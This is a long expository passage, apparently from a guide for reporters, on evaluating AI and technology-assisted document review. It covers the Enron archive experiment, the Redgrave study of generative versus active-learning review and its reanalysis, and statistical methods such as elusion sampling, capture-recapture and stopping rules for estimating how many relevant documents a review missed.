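*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a coarse-to-fine search that retrieves long passages but gives the agent short snippets. Long passages are easier to match to a question because they contain more context, but they fill up the agent's context window. CORE divides documents into overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens and retrieves the 300 closest to the query. A second model compares these with the query word by word and keeps ten, from different documents where possible. The agent receives only the best-matching snippet of roughly 100 tokens from each passage and can request the surrounding text. If a later search returns the same snippet, CORE replaces it with a short reference.

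Vuong and colleagues report that their system had higher accuracy and evidence recall than two other open-source systems in every test, across three models and three sets of questions. One set had only 57 questions but drew on a collection of 553 million documents, far too many to process one by one. A good search may be the only practical option for a collection that size. But the search returns only ten snippets per query, so an agent that uses it covers little of a large collection.

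### The Enron experiment

Most of these results come from researchers using prepared test questions. Tombs (2026), in *AI-Assisted Evidence and the Dossier Space Experiment*, proposed a more practical trial of whether existing AI tools could do evidential work that a court could examine. The Society for Computers and Law, a British association for people who work in technology law, published the plan in April 2026 and the results later that year.

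The evidence was the email archive of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Tombs, who is not a software engineer, used a standard Windows 11 workstation and ready-made AI services. The direct processing costs were about £500. He started with a version of the archive that held 517,402 files (2.24 GB) and later moved to the full release with all its attachments, which he found slower but no harder to work with. Getting usable copies of the archive was more difficult than setting up the computer.

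He gave the AI access to the files in two ways. In one, it could reach them only through a "custody server", a program that allowed a few functions, such as searching mailboxes and reading messages, and was supposed to log every request. In the other, it had direct, read-only access. One AI searched, a second supervised it, and a person approved each question.

The main test started from a May 2000 email about six failed trades, in which Torrey Moorer told Daren Farmer, "As per our phone conversation I sent you a fax". The team searched the archive for any other record of the call, the fax or the trades. Direct search took about 15 minutes and found 27 candidate messages, but nothing to confirm the call. The custody server took about 26 minutes, plus time to reconcile the results, and found 34 candidate messages. The team couldn't fully explain the difference because they hadn't kept the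 raw results of the direct search. The server's log was also less complete than they had believed.

A later run also found no independent record of the call or fax in Farmer's mailbox for that period, but it corrected two confident statements from earlier runs. A phrase that was supposedly unique in the archive appeared in 38 files, and there were 2,325 references to Moorer, not 16, so the earlier count had missed more than 99% of them. Some of these references may be in copies of the same email, but copies can hardly explain the whole difference.

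Tombs also had trouble with searches timing out, the AI losing context and tools changing during the project. He considers a failure the most valuable result, because it showed that an answer can be plausible without being defensible. A ledger with saved results would have solved some of these problems. Someone with two lists of identifiers could have compared the 27 messages with the 34 in minutes.

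Because of the privacy arrangement, such a ledger would have recorded little reading. Tombs estimates that less than 0.01% of the first archive left the workstation, since the remote models received only selected extracts and summaries. At four characters per token, that is at most about 56,000 tokens. The rest of the archive was only searched locally, so the conclusion about the phone call depends on the search terms. Processing every file would have cost roughly $80 with Haiku 5.5 or $1,600 with Sonnet 5.5, but would have required sending the whole archive to Anthropic. That is harmless for public emails but may be unacceptable for a confidential leak, in which case the newsroom needs a model that runs on its own computers.

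One of Tombs's neighbours, John Dudmesh, had worked at Enron, and the AI found his name in a spreadsheet attached to an email from the personnel department. If the archive had come without attachments, the AI would have missed him even if it had read every document without error, and the number of documents processed would still have matched the inventory. The inventory therefore has to include attachments.

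### What full coverage leaves unsolved

A model can process every document and still misjudge some. Suppose 1% of the 97,400 processed documents, or 974, are relevant. A model that misses one in ten of these and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the other 96,426 returns 877 relevant documents and 964 irrelevant ones. More than half the flagged documents are false alarms because irrelevant documents far outnumber relevant ones in the collection. A second pass over the flagged documents with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $64, not counting instructions and reasoning, and could remove many of the false alarms. It can't recover the 97 relevant documents that the first pass rejected. Reviewers can detect those misses only by sampling the rejected documents.

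Some facts are spread across several documents. An email that reads "Yes, go ahead" is unclear without the message it answers, and a company may have paid the same invoice from two accounts. Sending each email with the rest of its thread solves the first problem. Comparing every document with every other could solve the second, but it would take 4.7 billion model calls and cost about $57 million at $2 per million input tokens. A cheaper way is to have the model extract names, dates and amounts from each document and then use a program to look for matches. But this finds only connections between the details the model was told to extract.

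The model may also make the same mistake throughout the file. If it treats "Youssef Hadad" and Yusuf Haddad as different people, it will probably do so on every bank statement, and running the same prompt again will mostly repeat the error. A team of human reviewers makes more varied mistakes, so one of them might notice the pattern. But a uniform error is easy to correct once someone finds it, because the reporter can add the missing spelling to the instructions and run the program again.

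The question may be unclear. Tombs gives the example of a lawyer who asks how many times one person communicated with another. Someone has to decide whether a copied email counts, whether ten replies are ten communications or one, and what to do with duplicates in different mailboxes. If the instructions leave this open, the model may count a copied email in one document and ignore it in the next, while still giving every answer in a valid format. Running the program on a few hundred documents first and reading the ones it marks "unsure" reveals many of these questions before the full run, but a person still has to answer them.

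## Who decides which documents are relevant, and how AI compares with human review

Two careful people who follow the same instructions still disagree about whether many documents are relevant. Someone has to make those judgments before anyone can calculate recall, the share of relevant documents a tool found, so the same tool would get a different score with a different judge.

### How far reviewers disagree

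Researchers measure agreement between two reviewers by their overlap, also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents both mark relevant divided by the number at least one marks relevant. If each reviewer marks 100 documents and 50 are the same, they have marked 150 different documents between them, so the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. Documents that neither marks are left out, so agreement on a large number of irrelevant documents doesn't raise the overlap.

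*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects values from earlier research. The last column of the table is calculated by assuming that both sides marked the same number of documents as relevant. An overlap of J then means that each side found 2J/(1 + J) of the other's relevant documents.

| Who judged the documents | Overlap | Recall of one side, as judged by the other |
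|---|---|---|
| The original reviewers and two later teams, on a US Justice Department request | 0.158 and 0.163 | 27% and 28% |
| One retired analyst and two others | 0.295 and 0.350 | 46% and 52% |
| A state archivist, on the same records at two different times | 0.602 to 0.806 | 75% to 89% |

Even a tool that copied one retired analyst's judgments perfectly would find only about half of the documents another analyst judged relevant. The archivist would have missed between a tenth and a quarter of the documents he had judged relevant himself.

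Careful reviewers can disagree about relevance. One lawyer may count an email that mentions a failing valve only in passing, while another does not. One reviewer's decisions can still show which of two tools did better at the same task. But Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that recall estimates are valid only if they rest on independent judgements, and that litigation rarely meets this condition. They propose building blinded judgements into the review.

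### How CAL and S-CAL work

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is document review in which software trained on human decisions ranks or classifies documents by relevance. Lawyers used it for years before generative AI, so it is an established alternative to the newer tools. Continuous active learning (CAL) is a form of TAR in which the software keeps learning from reviewers' decisions until the review ends.

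1. A reviewer gives the program a starting point, such as one relevant document or a short description.
2. The program ranks the whole file by how likely each document is to be relevant.
3. The reviewer reads the documents at the top and marks each one relevant or not.
4. The program retrains on every decision so far and ranks the remaining documents again.
5. The reviewer repeats the last two steps until relevant documents become rare.

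A gain curve plots the number of relevant documents found against the number read. It usually climbs steeply and then flattens. If the first 100 documents include 60 relevant ones and the latest 100 include two, the reviewer is reading 50 documents for each relevant one and may decide to stop. A flat curve is good evidence that few documents like the ones already found remain. It is weaker evidence that the reviewer hasn't missed a group of relevant emails with unfamiliar wording, such as the inspection reports sent as "Q3 paperwork", because the program may have ranked them near the bottom.

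With CAL, a person reads every document that the review returns, so a large file with many relevant documents takes a lot of reading, however good the ranking. Scalable Continuous Active Learning (S-CAL) avoids this by asking people to judge only a sample. The program weights each sampled document by the number of documents it represents. Where it samples one document in 20, for example, each relevant document in the sample counts as 20. The program adds up the weights of the relevant documents to estimate how many lie above any point in the ranking, and from that the recall and precision of returning everything above that point. The lawyer uses these estimates to choose a cutoff, and nobody has to read most of the documents returned.

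### Comparisons before generative AI

In Blair and Maron's 1985 study, lawyers and paralegals searched the records rather than reading all of them. They found about 20% of the relevant documents but believed they had found at least 75%. This is evidence about people using a search tool, and it doesn't show that a team reading every document would miss 80%.

Lawyers comparing AI with human review usually cite a 2011 study in which Grossman and Cormack found two methods of technology-assisted review (TAR) more effective than exhaustive manual review. One method used rules and the other used machine learning. Courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have since approved TAR, citing their work directly or indirectly.

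Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) objected in *Humans Against the Machines* that courts and lawyers had read too much into the study. People had also reviewed documents for the TAR teams, so the results could not show that software alone beats people. To find out what human review adds after the software has made its selection, they sampled 1,602 documents from a very large case that the software had scored as likely to be responsive. Ordinary reviewers had judged each document, and experts then judged it again without seeing the first decision.

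| | Experts: responsive | Experts: not responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted | 1,190 | 194 |
| Reviewers rejected | 57 | 161 |

The reviewers raised precision from 77.8% to 86.0%. They also lowered recall from an assumed 75% to 71.6%, because they rejected 57 documents that the experts considered responsive. (Keeling and colleagues had originally reported a larger gain in precision and a smaller loss of recall, and corrected both figures after Grossman and Cormack found an error.)

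Keeling and colleagues emphasise the benefit to the client, which avoided handing over hundreds of thousands of irrelevant documents. But they estimated that the case contained 3.4 million responsive documents, so a loss of 3.4 percentage points would be about 118,000 of them. The final production had a much higher estimated recall of 92.7%, which Keeling and colleagues attribute partly to a rule requiring the client to include the attachments and covering emails of selected documents.

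Grossman and Cormack called it unremarkable that human review after technology-assisted review (TAR) lowers recall while raising precision. Five years later, the same trade-off explained most of a headline result about generative AI.

### The Redgrave study

In June 2026, Keeling, by then at the US law firm Redgrave, and three colleagues published a study comparing two products from Relativity, a maker of legal review software. One, aiR for Review, uses generative AI. The other, Relativity Active Learning (RAL), is an older machine-learning tool that ranks documents for human reviewers.

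Generative review starts from written instructions rather than examples. *Beyond the Bar*, an earlier study from Relativity and the firm Redgrave Data, tested this approach with GPT-4 in a live case. The study used a review protocol as the prompt, the same kind lawyers already write to tell human reviewers what to look for.

The Redgrave study used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document counted as responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

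For the human review, 24 contract reviewers worked with RAL for seven business days, a total of 1,123 hours. That is between one and a half and two minutes per document, depending on whether that total includes 10,595 documents they coded later. Their employer, the legal services company Cimplifi, says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that they didn't know they were taking part in a study. This strengthens the design, since people may work more carefully when they know someone is measuring them. The AI review took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time.

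An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and found 73 responsive. The table's number of documents returned is calculated from the published recall and precision. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance variation in the sample.

| Workflow | Returned, out of 1,000 | Responsive, out of 73 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
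| aiR | about 224 | 64 | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) |
| RAL and reviewers | about 120 | 47 | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |

In *Results Are In*, published on Relativity's own blog, Keeling argues for aiR. The aiR workflow needed 98% less human time than RAL and the reviewers, and it found more of the responsive documents. About 1% of the documents it set aside were responsive, compared with 3% for RAL and the reviewers. Keeling acknowledges that aiR was less precise but argues that irrelevant documents are easier to tolerate than missing ones in a high-stakes case. He also warns against treating the study as a benchmark for every matter.

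It is a good argument for anyone who worries mainly about missing documents, as most reporters should. But these figures don't establish his claim that aiR left behind fewer *important* documents, because they count a crucial memo and a marginal email equally.

Keeling blames the low precision partly on how few documents in the file were responsive, about 7%. Cormack and Grossman reply that this can't fully explain it. In the tests behind their 2011 study, only 0.3% to 1.5% of 569,034 emails were relevant to each topic, yet precision ranged from 67% to 88%. But those topics may have been easier to judge than "reckless disregard".

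### The reanalysis

RAL's 64% reflects the reviewers' decisions as well as the tool's selections, because RAL showed documents to the reviewers and only those they accepted counted as returned. aiR's selections counted without this check. Cormack and Grossman call the first kind of result "filtered" and the second "unfiltered", and they recalculated recall both ways for both tools.

| | Unfiltered: everything the tool selected | Filtered: only what the reviewers also accepted |
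|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% |
| RAL | 97.2% | 64% |

Redgrave's headline compared aiR's unfiltered 88% with RAL's filtered 64%. When both tools' selections went through the same reviewers, aiR's advantage disappeared. The filtered figures differ by only three or four documents out of 73, so they don't show that RAL was better either.

The recalculation also shows that the reviewers missed more of the responsive documents than the software did. A recall of 97.2% means that RAL selected 71 of the 73 responsive documents and missed two. The reviewers read those 71 and rejected 24, accepting the other 47.

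This probably explains a strange result in the Redgrave paper that Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR*. The human team did a standard quality check, sampling the documents it had set aside, and estimated its recall at 100%. The estimate was wrong, though the team, like Blair and Maron's searchers, had good reason to be confident. Cameron explains that when a reviewer wrongly rejects a responsive document, it is left out of the production and used to train the software, and the standard check can't detect the mistake.

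The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks because it seems to count every document RAL put in front of the reviewers, which was 34,409 documents, or 76% of the file. A random 76% of the file would contain about 76% of the responsive documents. aiR found 88% while returning only about 22% of the sample. Cormack and Grossman themselves say that using RAL unfiltered would probably cost too much for what it finds, and that aiR can beat RAL at some cutoffs.

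S-CAL is the fairer comparison for unfiltered aiR. Cormack and Grossman trained it on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' decisions and ran it 20 times. On average, it roughly matched aiR, whether aiR's cutoff included marginal documents or not. S-CAL could also reach a recall above 90%, which aiR could not, by including documents further down its ranking. Converting the documents to a suitable format took less than an hour, and training and running S-CAL then took eight seconds on ordinary hardware.

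At the speed of Redgrave's reviewers, people would need 50 to 65 hours to judge 2,000 documents, about three times as long as the lawyer spent on aiR. Contract reviewers cost less per hour than lawyers, but nobody can compare the total costs because Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what aiR would cost once a subscription's allowance runs out.

Agreement with the expert gives another way of comparing the methods.

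| Compared with the expert | Overlap |
|---|---|
| aiR, strict | 0.421 |
| S-CAL | 0.361 |
| Contract reviewers | 0.322 |
| aiR, liberal | 0.275 |

S-CAL's decisions matched the expert's more closely than did those of the reviewers who had trained it, perhaps because a model that learns from 2,000 decisions smooths out some of the reviewers' mistakes. But strict aiR's decisions matched his most closely, a result in the reanalysis that favours generative AI. With only 73 responsive documents, none of these differences is reliable. The person who wrote aiR's prompts may also have shared the expert's view of what counts as responsive, in which case part of aiR's score would reflect that shared view rather than better technology.

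Cormack and Grossman list other limitations. The study covered one case, with one team of reviewers and one set of prompts, and Redgrave keeps the prompts confidential. The 45,004 documents were not a random selection from the full collection of 1.4 million, so the results may not hold for the rest. The most important limitation for work on leaks is that the press has covered the opioid litigation heavily, and a language model may do worse on a case that its training data doesn't cover.

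Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cormack and Grossman developed CAL and S-CAL, and Grossman runs a law and consulting firm for electronic discovery, according to a note in Grossman and Cormack (2021). Keeling advises clients on such reviews. Relativity, which sells both tools, promotes the study as independent in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*. Redgrave did give Cormack and Grossman the data and help them understand it, and the reanalysis would have been impossible otherwise. The firm does not seem to have replied publicly to the reanalysis. In a Law360 article on 1 October, Keeling and Hanke (2026) returned to the general question of whether AI can make review more accurate without adding risk.

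### When the expert changes his mind

After the blind review, Redgrave showed the expert 151 documents that he had marked not responsive but aiR had flagged. This time he could read aiR's reasons and citations. He changed ten decisions to responsive and, according to Cameron, another six to borderline.

Keeling presents this as a benefit of combining people and AI. The expert kept his original decision on most of the documents, so he was not simply deferring to the tool, and ten extra documents can matter in a lawsuit. Cameron points out that the changes also weaken the standard used for every figure in the study. If the ten changes were right, the expert had missed ten of 83 responsive documents (12%) in his own blind review.

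He may have missed more, because Redgrave asked him to reconsider only documents that he had rejected and aiR had marked responsive. He did not recheck documents that both had rejected, or ones that he had marked responsive and aiR had rejected. Every document he added was therefore one that aiR had already found, so the second look could only improve aiR's score. With the ten changes, aiR's recall would rise slightly to 89% (74 of 83 responsive documents), and its precision would rise from 29% to 33%.

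It is also unclear whether aiR's explanations corrected the expert's mistakes or merely persuaded him to change his mind. Cameron suggests showing an expert AI reasoning for changes in both directions and having a second, independent expert decide which changes were right. Until someone does this, a newsroom that uses AI explanations to settle doubtful documents should record the reporter's own decision before the reporter sees the explanation.

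### Other recent comparisons

Some published tests use an earlier human review as the answer key. HaystackID's *Tuning GenAI Based Systems to Enhance Doc Review* (2025), a vendor's test on about 30,000 documents, does this, though it acknowledges that human review is imperfect. This method marks an AI tool wrong whenever it finds a relevant document that the human reviewers missed. The same method would have given the expert in the Redgrave data a recall of only 39% if the contract reviewers' decisions had been the answer key, because he rejected 61% of the documents they had accepted.

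Reveal, another vendor, advertises 96.95% agreement between its AI and people on a sample of 380 documents. Agreement, like accuracy, is a weak measure when few documents are relevant. A tool that returned nothing would have agreed with the expert on 92.7% of Redgrave's 1,000 documents. RAL and the reviewers each agreed with him on about 90%, and aiR on about 83%, even though aiR found more of the responsive documents than either. Readers can therefore learn little about omissions from a high agreement rate unless the vendor also gives the recall.

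Many language models did much worse than aiR in the medical screening test that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed. The test covered 18 models on three reviews, and in 46 of the 54 combinations, the model missed more than half of the relevant papers. Many of the models were small, and newer ones may do better.

The best model can also depend on how heavily omissions are weighted. In one software-engineering review of 9,695 articles, the model with the highest accuracy missed 63.3% of the relevant articles. Madeyski and colleagues then ranked the models with a measure that gives a missed article ten times the weight of a false alarm. The model that ranked first on that measure missed 5.8%. A newsroom could use the same weighting in its own tests, perhaps weighting missed documents more heavily when it plans to report that the documents don't contain something.

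Some older tools have also performed poorly in litigation. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) tested a provider's software against CAL in a real lawsuit, with trained barristers as reviewers. The software had lower recall and precision than CAL, took more effort and cost more per relevant document. The provider's recommended quality check gave improbably high estimates of recall, much as the human team's check did in the Redgrave study.

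Jeremy Pickens, an eDiscovery specialist, argued in a discussion reported by his employer, Elevate (2026), that sampling and validation methods matter more for a defensible result than the choice of technology. The Redgrave study partly supports this argument, since the same reviewers using the same software appeared to have a recall of 100% in one sample and 64% in another.

### "Human review is worse, so AI review is good enough"

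*Agentic Document Review* (2025), a vendor's white paper, argues that outsourced reviewers become less consistent as cases grow larger and more complex. This may well be true, and it is tempting to conclude that AI review must be good enough because the alternative is worse. That conclusion needs four premises:

- People miss many relevant documents.
- AI misses fewer.
- Human review is the right alternative to compare it with.
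- Doing better than human review is enough for the purpose.

People miss many documents, but the number varies widely. Redgrave's contract reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive. In the earlier case that Keeling and colleagues studied, reviewers rejected less than 5%. However, the software had already selected those documents as likely to be responsive, which may have made them easier to recognise. Some of these misses are disagreements over borderline documents rather than mistakes. A small team of reporters who know the subject may do much better than contract reviewers spending two minutes on each document.

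Whether AI misses fewer relevant documents than human reviewers depends on the model, the instructions and the cutoff. In the Redgrave study, aiR missed fewer than the contract reviewers did, with a recall of 88%. But aiR flagged about 224 documents in the sample, while the contract reviewers marked about 124, and marking more documents tends to turn up more of the relevant ones. Taking this into account, Cormack and Grossman consider aiR and manual review comparable. The weaker models in the medical tests would have been a poor replacement for either.

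Human and AI review can be combined. With S-CAL, people judge a sample and the software classifies the remaining documents. People and AI can also review the same documents separately. In the Redgrave sample, aiR found 64 of the 73 responsive documents and the reviewers found 48, with about 44 in common, so together they found about 68, or 93%. Keeping every document that either one marked would have produced more false alarms but missed fewer responsive documents than either did alone. Recall would have fallen to about 60% if only the documents marked by both had been kept. A newsroom that has junior staff discard documents from an AI tool's results is also keeping only what both select, and it should at least have someone senior check the discarded documents.

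A tool that is clearly better than people may still not be good enough to support a particular claim. aiR missed nine of the 73 responsive documents in the sample. Scaled up to all 45,004 documents, that would be about 400 missed. A lawyer may be able to defend such a result, since courts ask for a reasonable review rather than a perfect one. A reporter can use the tool to find leads and to support statements about the documents it found. But if the reporter wants to write that the directors received no warning before June, a March memo warning them could be among the 400 missed documents.

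The argument also depends on what "AI review" means. The tools in these comparisons labeled each document yes or no, and researchers could check those labels against an expert's. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that electronic discovery is the one area of law with a body of evidence to support relying on AI, but warns that this evidence doesn't carry over to generated documents. Each generated document is unique, so repeated tests have no fixed set of correct answers, and checking a document can take as much work as writing it. Cameron makes a similar point about the summaries and chronologies that the same software can produce for lawyers.

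The difference is even greater for a chatbot that searches first and then answers from a few retrieved passages. aiR processed all 45,004 documents, so its recall of 88% is not evidence that such a chatbot's answer is complete.

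## Estimating how much a review has missed

A recall of 88% in one lawsuit doesn't carry over to the next file, so each review needs its own estimate. Reviewers would have to read the whole file to count the missed documents exactly, but they can estimate a range much faster by reading a random sample of the documents that the tool set aside.

### Sampling the rejected documents

In the example of 100,000 documents, a tool returned 900, of which 700 were relevant, and rejected the other 99,100. The rejected documents include 300 relevant ones, so recall is 70%, but the reporter doesn't know either figure.

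The reporter can estimate how many relevant documents the review missed by running an elusion test. A program picks 1,500 of the 99,100 documents at random, and someone who knows the subject reads them. At a minute each, this takes 25 hours. Suppose four are relevant.

elusion = 4 / 1,500 ≈ 0.27%

missed documents ≈ 0.27% × 99,100 ≈ 264

recall ≈ 700 / (700 + 264) ≈ 73%

This is close to the true 70%, but partly by luck, because another sample might have contained two relevant documents or eight. An exact 95% confidence interval based on four finds puts elusion between 0.07% and 0.68%. The tool may therefore have missed between 72 and 675 documents, and its recall may be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. After 25 hours of reading, the reporter still can't tell whether the tool missed a tenth of the relevant documents or half of them. Reading four times as many documents would roughly halve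 the range for recall. If a sample of 6,000 contained 16 relevant documents, the range would be about 62% to 82%.

A common shortcut is to take the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. Here that would give a recall interval of 57% to 99%, with both limits too high. Webber (2012) compared several ways of calculating such intervals in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, cite his work as showing that the shortcut performs poorly for recall, and they use exact limits instead.

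A sample with no relevant documents doesn't prove that the tool missed none. If a share p of the rejected documents is relevant, the probability that a sample of n documents contains no relevant ones is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For a sample of 1,500 documents, 3/n is 0.2%, so as many as 198 relevant documents could remain among the 99,100 rejected.

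| Relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 | Estimated number missed | Upper limit (95% confidence) | Lower limit for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 198 | 78% |
| 1 | 66 | 313 | 69% |
| 2 | 132 | 415 | 63% |
| 4 | 264 | 604 | 54% |
| 8 | 529 | 952 | 42% |

These limits are one-sided, meaning they cover only the worst case and assign the whole 5% risk of error to it. The limit for four finds is therefore 54% here, compared with 51% in the two-sided interval.

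### Low elusion, low recall

When few documents are relevant to begin with, elusion can be low even if a review misses many of them. Only 1% of the documents in this file are relevant, so a tool that returned nothing would have an elusion of 1%. An elusion of 0.27%, which means that fewer than three in every thousand rejected documents are relevant, is therefore less impressive than it sounds. In the Redgrave study, the older software and its reviewers had a recall of 64%, although only 3% of the documents they set aside were responsive.

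The same elusion can occur with very different levels of recall. At an elusion of 0.3%, a tool that missed 300 of 400 relevant documents would have a recall of 25%. If the file instead had 10,000 relevant documents and the tool set aside 90,000 documents at the same elusion, it would have missed 270 relevant ones and its recall would be 97%. An elusion figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of relevant documents the tool found.

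Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a tool that flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. A sample of 300 from the 70,000 rejected sentences contains no relevant ones, which allows for up to 853 misses. They then sample 500 of the flagged sentences and find 100 relevant, which gives an estimate of at least 4,983 relevant sentences among all those flagged. Together, the two limits put recall at 85.3% or more, with 95% confidence. If the tool had found only 1,000 relevant sentences, the same 853 possible misses would allow a recall as low as 54%.

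Lawyers have often judged a sample by its size alone. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. Two percentage points of 99,100 documents is 1,982, nearly twice the number of relevant documents in the whole file. The margin is narrower when relevant documents are rare, but if the sample contained seven relevant documents, recall could still be anywhere between 54% and 86%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) concludes that a sample of this size may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

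### Drawing and judging the sample

The sample has to come from everything missing from the final result, not just the documents that the AI tool rejected. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a review in which keywords find 70% of the relevant documents, software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers accept 75% of what the software found, so the recall of the whole review is 42%. Sampling only the software's rejects would reveal only the loss at the second step. In a newsroom, the documents to be sampled should also include files that the tool failed to process.

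The person who reads the sample should not know that the tool rejected these documents. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who do know to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people who knew the answers. A newsroom can avoid this by mixing the 1,500 documents with some that the tool returned and hiding which are which.

Even a blind reader will miss some relevant documents or disagree with a colleague about them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for the misses by dividing the upper limit on missed documents by the share of relevant documents the reader can be relied on to recognise. If that share is 80% and the reader finds no relevant documents in the sample, the upper limit rises from 198 to 248.

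Repeating the test until it succeeds also makes the result too optimistic. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a common practice in which the team samples the unread documents and stops if none is relevant. Otherwise, the team gives the sample to the software as training data, continues the review and tests again. If 300 relevant documents remain among the 99,100 unread ones, a sample of 300 has a 40% chance of containing none of them. If the extra training finds almost nothing new, the chance that at least one of three samples contains no relevant documents is 79%, so a review with a recall of 70% would probably pass.

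One remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and split the 5% risk of error among them. With three tests, the rule of three becomes roughly a rule of four. A newsroom can use the documents from a failed test to improve its instructions, but it then needs a fresh sample to test the new ones.

### Checking for known documents

A reporter who already has ten relevant documents, perhaps from a court filing or a source, can check whether the tool finds them without being told about them. If recall is R, the tool finds all ten with probability R^10. At a recall of 74%, that probability is 5%, so finding all ten supports a recall above about 74% with 95% confidence. Finding nine of the ten supports only a recall above about 61% at the same confidence.

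This calculation assumes that the ten documents are a random sample of all the relevant ones. Lawyers can get such a sample by reading documents at random until they find ten relevant ones, which would mean reading about 1,000 in this file. A reporter's own list is rarely random, because it tends to consist of documents that are already well known or that an earlier search found easily.

A phrase search had originally found all 14 of the known tax returns in Quartz's test on the Mauritius Leaks, so they were not a random sample. If they had been, finding all 14 in the test would support a recall above about 81%.

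A reporter with no known relevant documents can write some and plant them in a copy of the file. This works well for testing specific weaknesses, such as misspelled names, scanning errors or euphemisms. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to calculate a limit on how often a search misses altered versions of relevant documents, but the limit covers only the alterations tested. Ten planted memos about a failing valve would not show whether the tool can find inspection reports sent as "Q3 paperwork".

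A failure is more informative than a success because the reporter learns what to fix, for example when the tool misses a planted "C'I'X Return". The reporter should also record every planted document and delete the copy afterwards, so that nobody later quotes an invented memo as evidence.

### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate the number of relevant documents from two independent searches.

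Suppose a second search finds 600 relevant documents, of which 500 are among the 700 that the first one found. The second search therefore found 500/700, or about 71%, of the first search's documents. If it found the same share of all the relevant documents, the total is

600 / (500/700) = 700 × 600 / 500 = 840.

The two searches together found 800 of the 1,000 relevant documents, so they missed 200. The estimate puts the number missed at only 40.

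The estimate is too low because the searches were not independent. The second search found 71% of the documents that the first had found, but only 33% of the 300 that the first had missed. Both did well on clearly worded emails and badly on poor scans and unusual vocabulary. The estimate can also be too high. If one search had covered mostly emails and the other mostly scanned letters, they might have had only 350 documents in common, and the estimate would have been 1,200.

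The Redgrave data give a rough idea of how capture-recapture works in practice. Of the 73 responsive documents in the expert's sample, the AI tool found 64 and the contract reviewers found 48, with about 44 found by both. The estimated total from these figures is about 70, only slightly below the true 73. But the two methods together found about 68 documents, so the estimate implies that they missed about two, when they missed about five.

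Two searches used to estimate what a review has missed, such as a reporter's own keyword search and a model that processes every document, should differ as much as possible. If many documents turn up in only one search, that is good evidence that many are still missing, but a large overlap may only mean that the searches have the same weaknesses.

### Deciding when to stop

In continuous active learning (CAL), the software keeps presenting the remaining documents most likely to be relevant, so someone has to decide when to stop. Lewis and colleagues distinguish heuristic stopping rules, which rely on patterns such as a falling share of relevant documents, from certification rules, which use a random sample to guarantee a level of recall.

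One heuristic, based on the usual sample size, has the reviewer stop after reading 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant document found. Someone who had found 700 relevant documents would stop after reading 3,239, whether or not another 300 relevant ones remained.

In the countdown method, the reviewer estimates the total number of relevant documents from a random sample at the start and stops after finding that many. Sampling error can make this estimate too low or too high. Suppose a file of 100,000 documents contains 1,000 relevant ones. A random sample of 1,500 should contain about 15 relevant documents, but 12 or 18 would not be unusual. With 12, the estimated total is 800, and the reviewer stops 200 documents short, believing that recall is 100%. With 18, the estimate is 1,200, and the reviewer reads the entire file without reaching that number.

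Lewis and colleagues propose a stopping rule that accounts for chance. Before the review, staff outside the main team read documents at random until they have found a set number of relevant ones, which they keep hidden from the main team. The main team stops reviewing once it has found enough of these documents. The table shows how many it must find for 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%. The second column assumes that 1% of the file is relevant.

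| Hidden relevant documents | Random documents to read first | Stop after finding | Estimated recall at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1,400 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 2,200 | 21 | 95% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 28 | 93% |
| 158 | 15,800 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 45,700 | 380 | 83% |

With only 14 hidden documents, the team has to find every one, and a single hard document can keep the review going for a long time. In one test by Lewis and colleagues, the most demanding of 100 trials took 14 times as much review work with 14 hidden documents as with 30. Larger samples mainly prevent the review from finding more than its target. That matters to a company that has to hand documents to its opponent, but a reporter would usually welcome the extra documents.

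Some newer stopping rules are based on the decision the review will inform instead of a recall target. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, stop when the documents read so far contain enough information for a decision. On medical reviews of diagnostic tests, this greatly reduced the reading, and in most cases the conclusions were consistent with all the available evidence. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticises existing rules for counting relevant documents without considering what each one contains, and bases its own rule on how useful further reading would be for the decision. These methods make sense when each new study shifts an average slightly, but they are riskier for an investigation, where a single unread document could overturn the story.

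### The S-CAL self-estimate

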